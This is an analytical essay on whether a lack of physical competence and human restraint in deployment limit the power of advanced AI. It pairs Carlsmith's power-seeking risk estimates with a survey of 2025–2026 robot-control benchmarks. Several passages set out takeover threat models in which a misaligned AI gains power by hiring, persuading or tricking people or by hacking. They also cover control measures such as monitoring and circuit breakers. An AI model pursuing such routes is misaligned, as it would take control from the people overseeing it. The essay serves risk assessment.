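# Physical ability and human restraint as limits on the power of AI

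## Two reasons a capable AI might not be powerful

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do many kinds of intellectual work, and some researchers worry that systems far better than people at such work could cause human extinction or leave people permanently without control of their own affairs. Skeptics give several responses. In two of them, they accept that an AI could become extremely clever but deny that this alone would make it dangerous. One is that an AI might reason well but still be unable to get things done in the physical world. The other is that people can choose not to use such a system because it seems unsafe or is unprofitable.

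Both reasons depend on the difference between capability and power. *Capability* is what an AI system can do on the tasks people set it, regardless of what they allow it to do in practice. *Power* is the ability to change the world as one intends, and it depends on resources, access and allies as well as capability. Suppose a farmer asks an AI to design a better irrigation pump, and it produces correct drawings, a parts list and machining instructions. The AI has shown capability, but somebody still has to buy the steel, book time on a lathe and assemble the pump. If the AI has no money, no workshop and nobody willing to act on the drawings, it can't get the pump built.

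*The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), by Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives a historical example of the same gap. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that nuclear fission made a new kind of bomb possible. He could not build one by himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them.

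### The arguments as premises

The first argument, A, concerns physical means. *Physical competence* here means skill at sensing, moving and handling things in the real world directly through machines. *Physical resources* include factories, laboratories, raw materials and labor.

- A1. Power requires physical competence or physical resources.
- A2. Even a very capable AI may lack them.
- A3. So an AI may be very capable and still harmless.

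The second argument, B, is about *deployment*, which means putting an AI system to real use, with the access and permissions that come with it. The same model can answer questions in a chat window with no access to other systems in one deployment and have access to a company's bank account in another.

- B1. An AI has only the access that people give it.
- B2. People can withhold access.
- B3. So people set the limit on its power.

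The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a version of A in 2018. According to Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Pinker quoted an older article by Ramez Naam on bottlenecks in hardware development, where some steps take physical time and have to come one after another. Lee argues more broadly that control of the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start out with none of these. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023), combine A and B: AI depends on people for its energy, chips and networks, and each major step toward a fully automated economy would give people a chance to intervene. (Such chances are the "checkpoints" in what Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI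 Existential Risk*, call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.)

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the most general version of B in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and describe a chain in which rising capability leads to rising power, and rising power to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. Many people who worry about superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work) doubt that anyone can stop such a system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather break the chain between capability and power. They mostly propose familiar methods from computer security and engineering, such as giving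 each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a preset limit.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, offers an explanation of why raw intelligence needs so much help, and it supports both arguments. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because his society has saved up its discoveries and learned to coordinate. An AI would need a place in that society too, and people might not grant it legal rights, pay or a hearing. Still, Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on stored knowledge and at coordinating. Grace adds that quantity matters, since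 systems that together slightly outperform the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems with the combined abilities of a million modern civilizations probably could.

A1 can be read in two ways, and each causes a problem for argument A. On a strict reading, the AI itself must have the hands or the machinery. That is plainly false of powerful people, since Truman could not have built a bomb and did not need to. On a looser reading, somebody or something has to move the matter. This is true but makes A2 harder to accept, because an AI might get somebody else to do it by hiring, persuading or tricking them. Szilard's letter is an awkward example for A because it did get a bomb built. However, it did not give Szilard control over the result, and Lee is right that an AI seeking power would presumably want to keep control.

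Argument B also has a gap, because the fact that people can do something doesn't mean they will. The "people" in B2 are many separate firms, governments and individuals, and one of them may grant the access that all the others refuse. B1 is doubtful too, since an AI might take access without permission. Carlsmith counts hacking among the possible routes to power, but notes that an AI's skill matters relative to the computer defenses of its time.

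Both arguments apply best when the danger is a *misaligned* AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and deliberate misuse as a separate route to catastrophe, and Argument A is much less reassuring about that route. For example, a terrorist who asks an AI how to make a pathogen provides the laboratory and does the physical work.

### Where the arguments meet the case for catastrophe

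Carlsmith's report breaks the case for catastrophe into six premises and puts a probability on each. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best people at tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. This definition does not require physical competence.

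Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true, and all of them use a deadline of 2070. The table also includes estimates from superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, whom the company Good Judgment asked to review the report. Carlsmith published their results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Argument against it |
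|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | B |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | B |
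| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | A |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% | |
| All six | about 5% | 1% | |

Argument B makes the premises on incentives and deployment less likely. If an AI is too risky or too unprofitable to use, fewer people will want to deploy it, and those who do may give it too little access to cause a trillion dollars of damage. Argument A applies to the fifth premise, which requires an AI that already seeks power to get it. Carlsmith calls this step "non-trivial". Developing new technology, for instance, can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and large installations are hard to hide.

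The division is only approximate. Whether humanity loses power also depends on whether people notice a failing system and shut it down, so some of argument B also applies to the fifth premise. Part of argument A is about extinction rather than disempowerment. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI would want to preserve humanity because it depends on human work. This is a much weaker reason to doubt disempowerment than to doubt extinction, since people could go on maintaining the power plants without being in charge.

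Carlsmith's total is a simple product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Halving any one factor therefore halves the total. If physical limits cut the chance of disempowerment from 40 to 20 percent, the total falls from 5.1 to 2.6 percent. If restraint (decisions not to build, release or use AI systems, or to limit their access) also halves the figure for incentives, the total falls to 1.3 percent. These reductions are substantial, but the remaining risk is still worrying for an event this bad. To bring the total down to one in a thousand using argument A alone, we would have to assign the fifth premise a probability of about 0.8 percent. The claim that an AI may lack physical means does not justify a number that low. We would have to be nearly sure that it will lack them and that nothing else will serve instead.

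The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They gave 90 percent to strong incentives, which counts against any version of B in which hardly anyone wants such systems. Their doubts begin with the trillion-dollar failure and are greatest about disempowerment. Replacing only Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment with their 5 percent gives a total of about 0.6 percent. That 5 percent is not necessarily a judgment about physical limits alone, because confidence that people would step in would also lower it.

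Multiplying the premises' probabilities may also understate the risk. The superforecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2 percent, yet their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1 percent. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, and that every added premise tends to lower the total. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. In *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland suspects that the report biases estimates downward by asking how humanity might fall into catastrophe instead of how it would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

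Carlsmith held the 5 percent loosely. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Earlier arrival of capable AI can hardly explain that change by itself, since setting the first premise to 100 percent and leaving the others alone yields only 7.9 percent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written before starting a job at that AI company, Carlsmith (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future, this time without a date. Carlsmith also calls there for coordinated and enforceable restraint, so that nobody builds superintelligence before people know much better how to do it safely. Carlsmith agrees with B that people could hold back, but does not count on their doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. They expect mainly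 market forces, with help from regulation, to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

### Machines, other means and permission

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. In the irrigation pump example, the first question is whether the AI can control machines, for example by running the lathe itself. The second is whether it can get the pump made by other means, such as sending the drawings to a machine shop and paying the bill. The third is whether people will let it do so, by giving it an email account and a budget.

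A robot that drops things is little evidence about what an AI could get done through people. Richards and colleagues write that AI "cannot physically hunt us", then consider whether it might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons on its behalf. Their answer to the manipulation worry is to teach people about AI and develop software against it, much as organizations now do against phishing. That may be good advice, but it concerns how well people can defend themselves, which doesn't depend on what robots can do. Carlsmith lists automated infrastructure separately from human labor, which an AI might obtain through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. Argument A requires both routes to be unavailable or too limited to matter, while argument B can succeed even if both are fully available, provided that people keep the AI from using them.

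The debate also conflates "not yet" with "never". Lee says of the shortage of capable robots that "this could change", and thinks robots might be doing a large share of physical work in a few decades. Richards and colleagues write that AI depends on people "for now". Narayanan and Kapoor ask what comes after the world they describe and answer, "We do not know." None of them gives a reason why machines could never do the physical work, and anyone who claims this would need to give one.

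Three decades from Lee's article is 2053, well inside Carlsmith's window, so Lee's argument is strong against a takeover within weeks of some breakthrough but much weaker against one by 2070. Lee replies that a slow takeover would leave plenty of time to change course. That may be true, but safety would then depend on what people do with the time, which is argument B again. Lee's own recommendations also depend on what people do. He wants safety-critical systems kept on separate networks controlled by on-site workers, and he urges caution about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones, so that ordinary commerce does not give an AI the physical means it now lacks.

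## Why reasoning ability may not carry over to physical skill

### Moravec's paradox

Argument A would be easy to accept if reasoning and physical competence were separate abilities, so that a machine could have a lot of one and almost none of the other. Roboticists have long suspected something like this. In the best-known statement of the idea, Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

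*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how early computers were better at reasoning than at handling objects. By 1965, computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their machines. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

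Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in absolute terms people do it badly. We overlooked this difference because everyone can see and walk, and because nothing else could reason better than we did. Moravec guessed that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

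Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age only partly explains why it is hard for machines. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that the skill must also have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it. The paradox surprises us partly because we judge how hard a task is by how much people differ at it, and heavy selection leaves people with similar abilities. Erdil also notes that the human genome is far too small to store the brain's connections, so evolution must mostly have improved the brain's design and how it learns. A machine that learns less efficiently might make up for that with more data.

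The paradox doesn't imply that machines will stay clumsy. Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs ten trillion operations per second, and Erdil's higher estimate is close to what a single modern AI chip can do, so a shortage of computing power no longer explains the clumsiness. Moravec expected robots after 2050 to be able to "replace human beings in every essential task", so citing the paradox as a lasting protection contradicts his own view.

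Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is a bad guide altogether. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, Narayanan observes that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers aren't interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out makes it seem that what is easy for people is hard for machines. Narayanan calls the belief that robotics will stay hard "false comfort". People used to say the same about computer vision, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, thanks to ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. The paradox does seem to be a bad basis for prediction, so to judge how long robots will remain clumsy, we have to look at what goes wrong when a computer controls one.

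### What makes robots hard to control

One cause is a lack of recorded robot experience. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody had been recording robot movements on that scale. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training material of a current vision-language model. The largest reported robot dataset amounted to about one year. Robot data has to combine video with the commands that moved the motors, and people usually collect it by steering a robot through the same task repeatedly by remote control.

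The one-year figure is already out of date. Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, a robot model from 2026, learned from half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years' worth. However, the company gathered this data with pincers that people wear while doing manual work, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, so a robot still has to learn to reproduce the movements with its own joints. When it had less data, the company had already declared in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics was "no longer limited by data". That seems premature, because by Goldberg's measure language models get about 1,750 times as much data as even GEN-1 did, although nobody knows whether robots need that much.

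More video might not be enough, because cameras miss much of what matters in handling things. When you screw a lid onto a jar, you feel whether the thread has caught and how hard you are squeezing, but a video of your hands shows neither. This is Rodney Brooks's main argument against current humanoid robots in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who lists what is missing when people steer robots remotely: force at the wrists, a sense of touch, and finger control much finer than open and close. Holson guesses that such robots are precise to within 1 to 3 centimeters, which is enough for folding towels, where the forces are small and the camera can see the grip. Brooks accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, but says engineers first processed the sound in ways that preserved what a listener needs. He says that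 "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data" (quoted in Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

Large AI models can also be too slow for physical tasks. A falling cup drops more than a meter in half a second, while a large model may take several seconds to produce its next command. Engineers usually have the slow model decide what to do and a small local program keep the robot arm on course. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, built a system in which the local program sends the arm a new target 50 times a second. This division of work is effective for moving a block on a table, but less so when the situation changes before the slow model can answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, ran 54 simulated tasks in two versions. The best model solved 23 when the clock stopped while it reasoned, but only 17 when the clock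 kept running.

An AI might make up for missing data by practicing in a simulator. Goldberg says this works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Handling an object depends on exactly where surfaces touch, how they bend, and how friction changes with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. So a robot can't learn to handle objects just by practicing overnight in software, the way a program can learn chess.

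Finally, hardware limits physical skill. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and durable enough for real industrial use. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Suction cups are also common. A cleverer model can't get touch readings from a hand without touch sensors. But Brooks also says that soft shipping packages and suction cups developed together, because the cups can grab soft packages quickly. Warehouse robots became useful partly because people changed the packages, and an AI with some say over how a factory works could also change objects to suit its robots.

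### Three ways to run a robot

A robot uses *actuators* to move. These are devices, such as motors and valves, that turn a signal into movement or force. An AI model can control them by writing a program, choosing ready-made movements, acting as a robot policy itself, or using a separate one. Suppose the job is to pick up a bolt and drop it into the housing of an irrigation pump.

To write control code, the model needs a description of the job and of the functions the robot offers, such as taking a picture or moving the gripper to a given position. It then writes a program that calls them. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra do this for a two-armed robot. The program used an image model to find the named object, combined the result with depth readings to build a three-dimensional scene, planned a path for the gripper, and sent it to the robot's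 controller. One engineer could get this working in a couple of evenings, work that used to take several engineers several months.

The large model's slowness doesn't matter, because it finishes its work before the arm moves. But the program has to allow for every case in advance, and Toropov's failed almost every time on objects with unusual shapes, such as clamps. Moravec had already complained in *Robots That Rove* that a mobile robot is free to search the world for "the combination that will mess up your plan". Such programs also depend on functions that people wrote beforehand. In *CaP-X* (2026), a test of 12 models, success rates fell as the researchers removed the more convenient functions and left only basic ones.

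A model can instead choose from a menu of ready-made movements. It receives the menu and pictures or a description of the scene, then outputs the name of a movement and a few details, such as where to grip the bolt and where to let go. In Ge and colleagues' system, a single pick-and-place command covers approaching, gripping, carrying, releasing and backing away. The model chooses again only when the arm has finished, so it makes far fewer decisions than if it directed every small motion.

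Choosing movements from a menu fails when the menu lacks the right movement or the model picks the wrong spot. The first version of the pick-and-place command rejected every attempt to grip a shirt because its checks treated the shirt as a large rigid object. Even after the command improved, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 often chose the very tip of the sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing. In Toropov's trials, choosing movements from text descriptions was the least successful method.

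A *robot policy* is a trained model that turns camera images and other readings into a robot's movements. A general AI model can do this job itself. It receives an image and the arm's position, outputs a small movement, and repeats this with a new image until the bolt is in the housing. Nobody has to plan for the clamps in advance, and this method did best on Toropov's harder test. But the model's slowness now affects every movement, and each attempt cost about $5.

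Alternatively, a general model can direct a faster policy already trained on robot data. The general model supplies an instruction such as "pick up the bolt", the policy produces the movements, and the general model checks the result. This avoids the fixed menu but brings back the data problem, because such a policy needs demonstrations, as *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) notes. An AI can also train its own policy where simulation is good enough. For a simulated soccer match between humanoid robots, Wang and colleagues gave AI agents a graphics processor and training software. Most agents trained a policy, and only trained policies won.

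The same model can switch between methods of controlling a robot. Wang and colleagues let agents choose which method to use. When the simulator paused for the agents, they steered the robot one short movement at a time in 61 percent of attempts. When the simulator kept running, they wrote programs in 97 percent of attempts.

### Small errors over many steps

Building a whole pump takes many steps, and small error rates add up. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets through *n* steps in a row with probability *pⁿ*:

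0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A robot that gets 99 percent of its steps right will fail most jobs that take 100 steps. To complete 99 percent of those jobs, it could get only about one step in 10,000 wrong. Generalist AI has said that some tasks need success rates above 99 percent to be useful, according to The Robot Report.

The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the job. If the robot instead notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, a 99 percent success rate per step effectively becomes 1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*). Repairing nine mistakes out of ten raises that rate to 99.9 percent and the chance of finishing the job from 37 to 90 percent, even though the robot moves no better than before.

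Ge and colleagues found a large benefit from this kind of correction. Models that decided what to do next after each movement succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts, while programs the models had written in advance, using the same ready-made movements, succeeded in 12 of 50. The programs could also respond to results, but only in ways the model had planned for.

Some mistakes in a real workshop, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone, though. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra return the simulator to an earlier moment without limit, its success rate rose from 28 to 53 percent. This helped more than giving it the exact state of every object, which made almost no difference at steps that needed precision. Different models also tended to fail at the same step of a task, which suggests that a second try will often fail for the same reason as the first. In that case, the simple formula for repairs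 is too optimistic.

Commercial robots often rely on people to help them recover from failures. Goldberg, who co-founded Ambi Robotics, says its sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and human operators step in. Remote operators guide Waymo's driverless taxis in unfamiliar situations. A business can accept this reliance, but an AI acting against people's wishes would probably lose their help and would need other machines to do the repairs.

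### The claim that intelligence needs a body

The obstacles so far have been practical, but Venkatesh Rao's essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* makes the more fundamental claim that it is meaningless to talk of superintelligence in a system trained only on internet data. Rao borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that there is "something it is like" to be a bat, and argues that words like "intelligence" and "intention" properly apply only to things that have their own experience of a coherent world.

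Rao names two conditions that help to produce it. A system is *situated* if it has a particular location and a boundary between itself and everything else. It is *embodied* if it is made of matter that it cares about, for example by trying to protect or extend it. Rao thinks internet data provides neither, because it is a "junk-heap" of recorded sensations without space, distance or physics. To Rao, a superintelligent GPT-3 makes as little sense as a superintelligent shade of blue. Rao grants that training an AI in a robot body is more promising, but thinks it is about as likely to create a distinctive problem of misaligned AI as we are to discover that ghosts are real.

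The obvious reply is that people can train AI in robot bodies if physical skill requires it. A commenter on Rao's essay asks whether disaster would then be prevented because nobody will ever build such an AI, because it will not want to crush humanity, or because it will be unable to. Rao does not say in the essay. The first answer looks especially weak now that companies are collecting hundreds of thousands of hours of physical training data.

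Another problem with the argument is that it concerns experience, while the danger depends on what a system does. A chess program can beat you whether or not it experiences anything. Rao also allows that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, may have had a limited experience of a world. AlphaGo Zero had no physical body, so by Rao's standard a simulated world might be enough.

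### What general models bring to robotics

Many researchers now think that general models learn a good deal about objects, space and cause and effect from text and images, and can use that knowledge to control machines they have never been trained on. Ge and colleagues report that when testers randomized the layout of objects, trained robot policies kept a median of 12 to 16 percent of their previous success, whereas GPT-6 Astra kept 87 percent. A policy that has mainly learned to imitate movements may reach for the place where a cup used to be, while a model that recognizes the cup can look for it in its new place.

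General models can also improve their own control code. After the pick-and-place command rejected the shirt, an AI programming agent revised the command seven times, with a person guiding it in plain language. The agent added a way to pinch cloth, coordinated the two arms, and adjusted how high above a folded layer the fingers let go. *CaP-X* describes an agent that, without extra training, came close to human reliability on several tasks in simulation and on real robots.

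Goldberg's advice for the next few years was to combine learning with traditional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data as they go. This approach used to take a lot of skilled engineers' time, but AI can now do much of the programming, which weakens the argument from missing data.

Knowing how a job should be done is different from being able to do it. With the finished shirt-folding command, a person choosing where to pinch succeeded in four of five simulated attempts, while four AI models together managed three of 20. The person used the same robot and code, so the models' main weakness was choosing where to grip. In another simulated task, from Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 had to fit the front guard onto a fan. The guard would go on if it was within 5 degrees of straight. The model held it at least 36 degrees off and kept pushing, which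 moved the whole fan.

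## What robot tests of 2025 and 2026 show

Since 2025, companies and research groups have measured the gap between reasoning and physical competence by connecting general AI models to robots and giving them tasks. The best scores range from zero to 95 percent, and the same model can score near both extremes within a few months. The scores therefore mean little unless we know what the robot had to do, who or what prepared it, and what the testers counted as success.

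### A robot without arms and a robot dog

Researchers at the company Andon Labs began with a test that required no handling of objects. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. A model could drive a given distance, turn, go to a point on a map, take photographs and exchange messages with people. The task was to bring somebody the butter. The researchers tested the whole task and five parts of it, such as working out from a "keep refrigerated" label which package probably held the butter.

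Three people who knew neither the tasks nor the floor plan steered the same robot through a web page and averaged 95 percent. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 percent. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for robotics, scored 27 percent. In one task the user had moved away from the marked spot, and the robot had to notice this and ask where the user was. Only the people ever did this, and they did it every time. Grok 4 drove the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing one delivery, before anyone had confirmed taking the butter.

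None of these failures involved fingers, so part of what looked like physical clumsiness in 2025 was poor judgment about space and people, which a better general model might fix without new hardware. Each model had only five attempts at each task, so the ranking among the leading models means little, but the gap to 95 percent is too large to be luck.

Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog allow a direct comparison between 2025 and 2026. In August 2025 the company randomly assigned employees who were not robotics experts to two teams, one with its model Claude and one without. Each team had to connect to the dog's sensors, write a program to steer it, track its path, and make it fetch a beach ball by itself. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that the team with Claude took 181 minutes for the four stages that both teams completed, while the team without Claude took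 361. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone, because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the same four stages in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the faster human team. It worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new stage. Nearly all of the work in these stages was programming, however, which we would expect a language model to excel at.

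The model did much worse with the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock it toward the starting point, but it controlled the ball too poorly to bring it back. With some practice, the amateurs using the hand controller had learned to nudge the ball home. But they also failed at the last stage, when they had to write a program to do the same job, and a colleague with more robotics experience had to write one that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably complete this stage with more time and better supporting software.

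A month later Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a broader set of tests, most of them in simulation. It showed that a model's success depends heavily on how it controls the robot. Some tests had models move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose each movement themselves, they succeeded in 0 to 5.5 percent of attempts. They did far better when a trained robot policy proposed movements that the model could accept, change or replace, but every model still did worse on the standard tasks than the policy did alone. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models in the tests, overrode good proposals too often.

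The benefit appeared on three new tasks that the policy could not do by itself, where some attempts succeeded with help from the better models. Small aids to perception also helped. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent when it could place a cursor on the camera image and get the name and distance of the object under it. This suggests that the model often knew what to do but misjudged where things were. Similar misjudgments occurred with a real robot dog. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door until somebody stopped it.

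### General models with real arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within weeks people had used it to paint pictures, slice cucumbers and stack blocks with robot arms. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, writes that Astra briefly topped the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialized policies such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. Unlike most earlier general models, Astra could specify the gripper's positions itself. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that this had "kind of shocked people", but that "currently it's not very useful". Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement.

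Demonstration videos tend to leave out failures, so counted attempts are more informative. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The puzzle piece needs much more exact placement than the block, which can land almost anywhere in the bowl.

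Ember-0, from the robot infrastructure company XDOF, is a larger test on real machines. Its 16 tasks for a two-armed robot include tool use, delicate gripping and work with cloth. XDOF runs each task 30 times across six identical workstations, and people label the failed grips and collisions. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2 percent two months later. That is about 94 and 198 successes in 480 attempts, so chance can't explain the improvement.

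GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. XDOF expects models to come close to the maximum score soon. The tasks last minutes and take place at a prepared workstation, and the best model still fails at them more often than it succeeds.

### Simulated households and specialized rivals

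The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis previewed a test with physical robot arms in October 2026 and followed it in November with one using a simulated humanoid. The humanoid is a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice runs in different scenes and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, and starts each one with a fresh copy of those files.

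Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 runs of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking the robot to a goal without moving any packages. Every model completed the walking task each time. Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 runs on the other six tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack in 90 runs, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

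A different mix of tasks could therefore have produced a score of 90 or 20. The abacus and the piano require precise pressing and sliding, but they stay in place, and a language model can easily work out the sum or the order of the keys. Laundry is harder to handle because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

Artificial Analysis compared general models with one another. RoboColiseum, a simulation platform with 78 tasks, also included specialized robot policies. *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (机器之心, 2026) gives the overall scores from October. Two specialized policies, Paimon and HiDream-O1-Embodied, had the highest scores, with 77.54 and 76.92 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were nearly level with them, at 76.28 and 75.99.

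Despite the near-tie, the general models and the specialized policies had different strengths. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol beat every listed policy at following instructions and understanding space. On general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, the four general models scored between 38.79 and 46.70 and the specialized policies between 63.20 and 66.13, so the best general model was 16.5 points behind the weakest listed policy. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the policies kept their own training and control settings. Gemini 4 Argon also ran with less reasoning than the other general models because its slower setting would have taken too long.

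Some of the failures help explain the manipulation scores. Astra first approached a cooking pot at an awkward angle, then lifted it securely with both hands once the researchers told it how to grip the handles. It picked up a phone charger but could not line up the plug. When it controlled hands with 20 finger joints each, it moved the fingers and touched a bowl but never got a stable hold, even when given the exact positions of the fingers and palm. Better advice can evidently fix a bad choice of grip, but it was not enough to let Astra coordinate many fingers at once.

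### From single movements to whole jobs

*Robots' Last Exam*, which its developers opened to the public on November 28, 2026, tests whole jobs, such as making milk tea, making a latte or scanning purchases at a till, rather than single actions such as moving a cup. These are real jobs, but models do them in simulated workplaces, which the developers built from photographs and videos of people at work. The simulated equipment functions, so a purchase appears on the till only if its barcode is in the scanner's view. A model gets roughly the information a new employee would have, but no list of steps. It has one attempt, and the testers check the finished product.

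新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports the first results on 16 jobs. All nine models scored zero with a simulated two-armed mobile robot. A model that succeeds at about one job in six could still fail all 16 through bad luck, but the nine models together failed all 144 attempts.

The developers then removed the robot's body and had each model direct two free-floating grippers and a movable camera, so it no longer had to manage joints, reach or where to park the base. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. These models could sometimes plan and complete a whole job when they did not have to work out how to move an arm. Fable 5.2 took about five hours per job and processed some 54 million tokens (pieces of text and images) along the way.

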